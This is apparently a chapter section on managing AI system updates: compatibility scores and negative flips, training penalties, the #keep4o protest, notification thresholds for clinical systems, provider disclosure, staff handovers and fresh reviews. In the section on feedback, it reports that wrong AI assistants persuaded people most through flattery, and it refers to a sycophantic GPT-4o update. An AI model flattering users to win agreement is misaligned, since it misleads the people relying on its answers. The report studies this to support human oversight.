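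The payments in the game show why those five items matter. A worker who knows exactly which 80 answers to accept earns 80 × 4 = 320 cents. If the worker accepts the same 80 after the update, 75 are right and 5 are wrong, so the worker earns only 75 × 4 − 5 × 16 = 220 cents. Earnings rise to 340 cents only if the worker learns the new pattern completely. Each lost success costs the worker 20 cents immediately. Each corrected mistake adds 4 cents, but only after the worker has learned to accept that answer.

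An update that scores below 100% does not affect every user. Bansal and colleagues call an update locally compatible with a user if it preserves all the correct answers the user relies on. A doctor who always double-checks predictions for elderly patients loses little when the system gets worse at those predictions. A globally compatible update preserves every correct answer, so it is safe for all users, but it is rarely achievable.

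The score is the share of tasks the old version got right that the new version also gets right, so each negative flip lowers it. The five ordinary updates in Sheng and Lu's study scored 71% to 75% on MMLU-Pro. Testers should also score two runs of the old version against each other, since even an unchanged system may score below 100%.

Ordinary training does little to protect compatibility. To predict each of three outcomes (reoffending, credit default and death in hospital), Bansal and colleagues trained one classifier on 200 examples and a second on 5,000. The second was always more accurate, but compatibility scores were only 40% to 76%. Most product updates are smaller changes than a 25-fold increase in training data, so these scores may be unusually low.

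### Training for compatibility and its cost

Developers can make an update more compatible by penalising new mistakes more heavily. Training normally minimises a loss *L*, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are. Bansal and colleagues minimise

*L* + λ*D*,

where *D* is the same loss counted only on examples that the old model got right. These examples therefore count 1 + λ times as much as the others. With λ = 2, losing an old success costs three times as much as failing to correct an old mistake.

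In tests, developers could gain some compatibility with almost no loss of accuracy, but high compatibility clearly reduced accuracy. Training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities worked less well, because the new model copied the old one's unreliable confidence.

Later work tries to improve the trade-off. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to individual users, which improved the trade-off by about 13% on average, though results varied widely between users. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) deals with image classifiers that learn new categories. Answers flip easily when the correct category scores only slightly higher than its rivals, so the method preserves the old model's margins between them.

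A developer could retrain the users instead, but Bansal and colleagues doubt that this is practical when updates are frequent and change many things at once. Customers of hosted models control neither the training nor the timing of updates, but they can calculate the compatibility score on their own test items and use it when choosing between candidate versions. In the retest of the city's housing chatbot, the chatbot failed 5 of the 294 items it had previously passed, so the score was 98%.

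### What users notice after an update

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model, and many users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes users who had learned GPT-4o's quirks, refined their prompts and built work processes around its answers. When OpenAI suddenly replaced the model, they felt they had lost that work. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found that the protest was also about how OpenAI managed the change and how much choice users had. It adds that updates affect some users and uses much more than others.

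Users can notice that a model has changed and still be wrong about what changed. Many protesters said the newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, ran three OpenAI models through 14 emotionally difficult conversations, five times each, and had an AI judge score the 2,100 answers from 1 to 10.

| | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
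| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding harmful or overreaching advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The empathy scores did not differ significantly, but the other two measures moved in opposite directions. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a shift in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy.

This conclusion goes further than the data. The judge was the researchers' own commercial product, and it may not measure the warmth that users missed. The study also tested GPT-5-mini instead of the full GPT-5, and it accessed the models through the API. In Kirgis and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o behaved differently through the API than on ChatGPT's website. Complaints are still a useful sign that something has changed, and an organisation should save the conversations behind them so that testers can find out what changed.

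### Feedback and side-by-side comparisons

Users may not notice that a system has become unreliable unless they find out which answers were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a series of reasoning questions with an AI assistant. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one.

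When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they followed the helpful one 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, but the difference was not reliable. Reliance usually started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. Flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with successful persuasion, which is a particular concern after an update like the one to GPT-4o in April 2025.

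These assistants stayed on the same version throughout the experiment, and each participant had only five conversations. Still, the results suggest that operators need regular cases with known answers, especially after an update. Asking operators whether they agree with the system is a weaker substitute. In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, radiologists could click to agree or disagree with the AI's output. A sudden rise in disagreement can reveal a change, but agreement does not show the answer was right.

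Side-by-side comparisons can also help if the examples are well chosen. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) reports a study of 280 people who corrected the moves of a simple game-playing agent. After each of five rounds, the system proposed an updated agent. Some participants saw the old and new agents play on the board they had just corrected, others on a random board, and others on the board where the two agents' scores differed most. A control group received only a notice of each update, which took effect automatically.

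When an update made the agent worse overall, people who saw the board with the largest difference made the right choice 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the familiar board. The second figure is below the 50% expected from guessing, even though the researchers had warned everyone that updates could be harmful. Both groups were about equally satisfied with the explanations, so asking staff whether they liked an update notice does not show whether it helped them.

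The participants were not experts, and the researchers knew the exact score of every game. In real work, the most striking difference may be rare. The city could therefore show its staff the five cases in which the chatbot got worse, and tell them that these were out of 300 and that two others improved.

### Deciding when to tell users

To avoid flooding users with notices, Ferrario and Hatherley propose a rule for deciding which updates they should hear about:

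1. Before deployment, list the properties that define correct functioning, such as accuracy, robustness and effective human oversight, and specify how to measure each one. This list is the system's trustworthiness profile.
2. After each update, take the measurements and assign the system to a level, as in the drift bound described earlier.
3. If the level has changed, escalate, for example by restoring the old version or reassessing the system.
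4. If the level is the same, calculate how far the measurements have moved since deployment. A simple distance is Δ = Σ |*m*ᵢ(*t*) − *m*ᵢ(*t*₀)|, where *m*ᵢ(*t*) is the current value of property *i* and *m*ᵢ(*t*₀) is its value at deployment.
5. If Δ exceeds a threshold ε, tell the users.

The last two steps cover updates that are acceptable to a regulator but could still mislead someone who knows the system well. Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate them with a system for emergency stroke care that recommends treating a patient on site, transferring the patient to a specialist centre, or monitoring and reassessing. Doctors have very little time, so they rely on what they have learned about how the system behaves.

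After eight months, a firmware upgrade changes the images from the hospital network's CT scanners. The provider retrains the model on recent cases and adjusts its decision threshold. Overall performance improves slightly and the level stays the same. But the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and its recommendations for borderline cases switch more often between treatment and transfer.

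Under the framework, doctors see a short notice on the screen they already use. It gives the date of the update and warns that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ. One tap shows which recommendations changed, for which patients and in which direction. The hospital's managers get a structured summary, and auditors get the full record.

Ferrario and Hatherley also consider a case without a notice. Four days after the update, a doctor unaware of it wrongly keeps a patient for monitoring, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived. Neither can show that this doctor knew about the change. A recorded notice would provide that evidence, though a click on a banner proves only that someone received the notice.

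Hatherley earlier suggested "update cards", which would describe what changed in each version, and "bi-factual" explanations. A bi-factual explanation would tell a doctor why the current version diagnosed a patient differently from how an earlier version diagnosed a similar patient. Hatherley warns that such explanations would only approximate the change in the model's reasoning. They could also make users overconfident or give them too much to read.

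### Setting the thresholds

The rule detects changes only in the properties that someone chose to measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stroke system's profile contains its overall accuracy, which rises from 0.91 to 0.92, and its calibration error, which stays at 0.03. Then Δ is 0.01, and with ε at 0.05 nobody is notified of the update. If the profile also includes the share of patients over 75 whom the system recommends for transfer, and that share rises from 0.30 to 0.41, Δ is 0.12 and the doctors get a notice.

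Ferrario and Hatherley compare each update with the system at deployment, so once an update has crossed the threshold for notifying users, later versions that behave the same way as that update trigger the same notice again. Providers could instead compare each update with the last version that users were told about. Small changes would still add up until they triggered a notice, but new staff would need a summary of earlier notices.

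Ferrario and Hatherley expect providers and deployers to choose the measures and thresholds case by case and to document their reasons. A provider that decides not to disclose an update is responsible for that decision, which reviewers can examine later. The hospital is better placed to judge which changes would disrupt its work, and the provider is better placed to measure them. A sensible division is for the hospital to set ε, the provider to calculate Δ, and an auditor to check a sample of undisclosed updates.

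A null test gives a lower limit for ε, because ordinary variation should not trigger notices. The upper limit is the smallest change that makes doctors' decisions worse, and finding it would require experiments with doctors. Ferrario and Hatherley have not tested their framework on a real system. They leave to future research the choice of measures and thresholds and the effect of notices on users. Solomon and colleagues' results make it plausible that a well-chosen comparison would help, but those results come from a game.

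Deployers also cannot pass on information that providers don't give them. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine AI providers on how well they disclose changes after release, and the average was 44% of the available points. Only two providers published a central list of which snapshot each alias pointed to, and none let an outsider trace an answer back to the safety evaluation of the version that produced it. One person did the scoring, though a colleague checked the evidence.

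Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers disclose or re-evaluate changes when a system gains new capabilities, its behaviour shifts measurably, or its components change. The component trigger could complement Ferrario and Hatherley's rule by flagging a new filter before anyone has measured its effects.

### Handing over when staff change

An organisation can also lose its understanding of a system when the people who understand it leave, even if the system is not updated. The hospital in the stroke example trained its staff when the system arrived, but that does not help a doctor who joined six months later. Jones and colleagues' finding that reliance starts high suggests that newcomers may trust a system too much until they have seen it fail. New evaluators and auditors have a similar problem, because reports seldom record which odd results still worried their predecessors.

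When nine children's hospitals in the US and Canada introduced I-PASS, a structured procedure for handing over patients between shifts, medical errors fell by 23%. The outgoing doctor describes how ill each patient is, what remains to be done and what might go wrong, and the incoming doctor repeats the main points back. The hospitals compared errors before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed. An AI system differs from a patient, but repeating the main points back is an easy way to find out what a successor has misunderstood.

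For the city's housing chatbot, a handover might include the following:

| Item | Example | Risk if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Open anomalies | The chatbot twice gave a tenant someone else's appointment time; cause unknown | The successor treats a third case as the first |
| Known false alarms | The personal-data filter flags the housing office's own phone number | Staff waste time, or start ignoring the filter |
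| Reasons for past decisions | The rent-balance tool is off because nobody has tested whether it reveals balances to other people | The successor switches it on |
| Unresolved disagreements | One reviewer thinks the judge is too lenient about partial addresses | The successor takes the pass rate as settled |
| Access and deadlines | Who holds the secret reference prompts, and when the provider may retire the model | The team cannot repeat its tests |

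Each entry needs a date and the configuration it describes. This matters most for false alarms because an alert that was false for one version may be real for the next. If an update makes the chatbot reveal tenants' phone numbers, someone following old advice to ignore phone-number alerts may dismiss the evidence. The team should therefore recheck its list of false alarms after every update and delete entries it cannot confirm.

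It also helps to have the outgoing and incoming reviewers overlap. If both independently assess the same 50 conversations, their disagreements show which of the outgoing reviewer's standards were never written down. Organisations use the same method to compare an old AI judge with a new one.

### Reviewing the system without the old account

A good handover also passes on the predecessor's mistakes. Someone who reads that an anomaly is harmless will probably look at it less carefully, and may not test a safeguard described as working. Anthropic's missing classifiers went unnoticed for almost a year, and a reviewer who started from a description of the safeguards could easily have assumed they covered every platform.

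Organisations can reduce this risk by having some reviewers begin without the old account. Each reviewer receives the system, its intended purpose, its requirements and the raw outputs of earlier tests, but no earlier conclusions. The reviewer lists the problems they find and only then compares that list with the existing one.

The overlap between the lists gives a rough estimate of how many problems both have missed. Suppose the old account lists 12 problems and the new reviewer finds 10, including 6 of those 12. If the reviewer also found half of all the problems, there are about 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20 in total. The two lists together contain 16, so about 4 remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both reviewers tend to find the obvious problems. The estimate also fails if the new reviewer has read the old list first.

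Rotating reviewers serves the same purpose over a longer period. US law, for example, requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to step down after five years. An AI system may go through many versions in that time, so it makes more sense to rotate reviewers after a set number of full reassessments. Replacing them one at a time keeps someone on the team who remembers the previous assessment.

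A fresh review takes time, and a newcomer may miss a rare fault that took the previous team months to find. Operators of a live system should therefore always get the full handover immediately, because withholding information about a known danger could cause harm. Only the reviewer checking the old account should work without the handover, and only until they have recorded their own findings.
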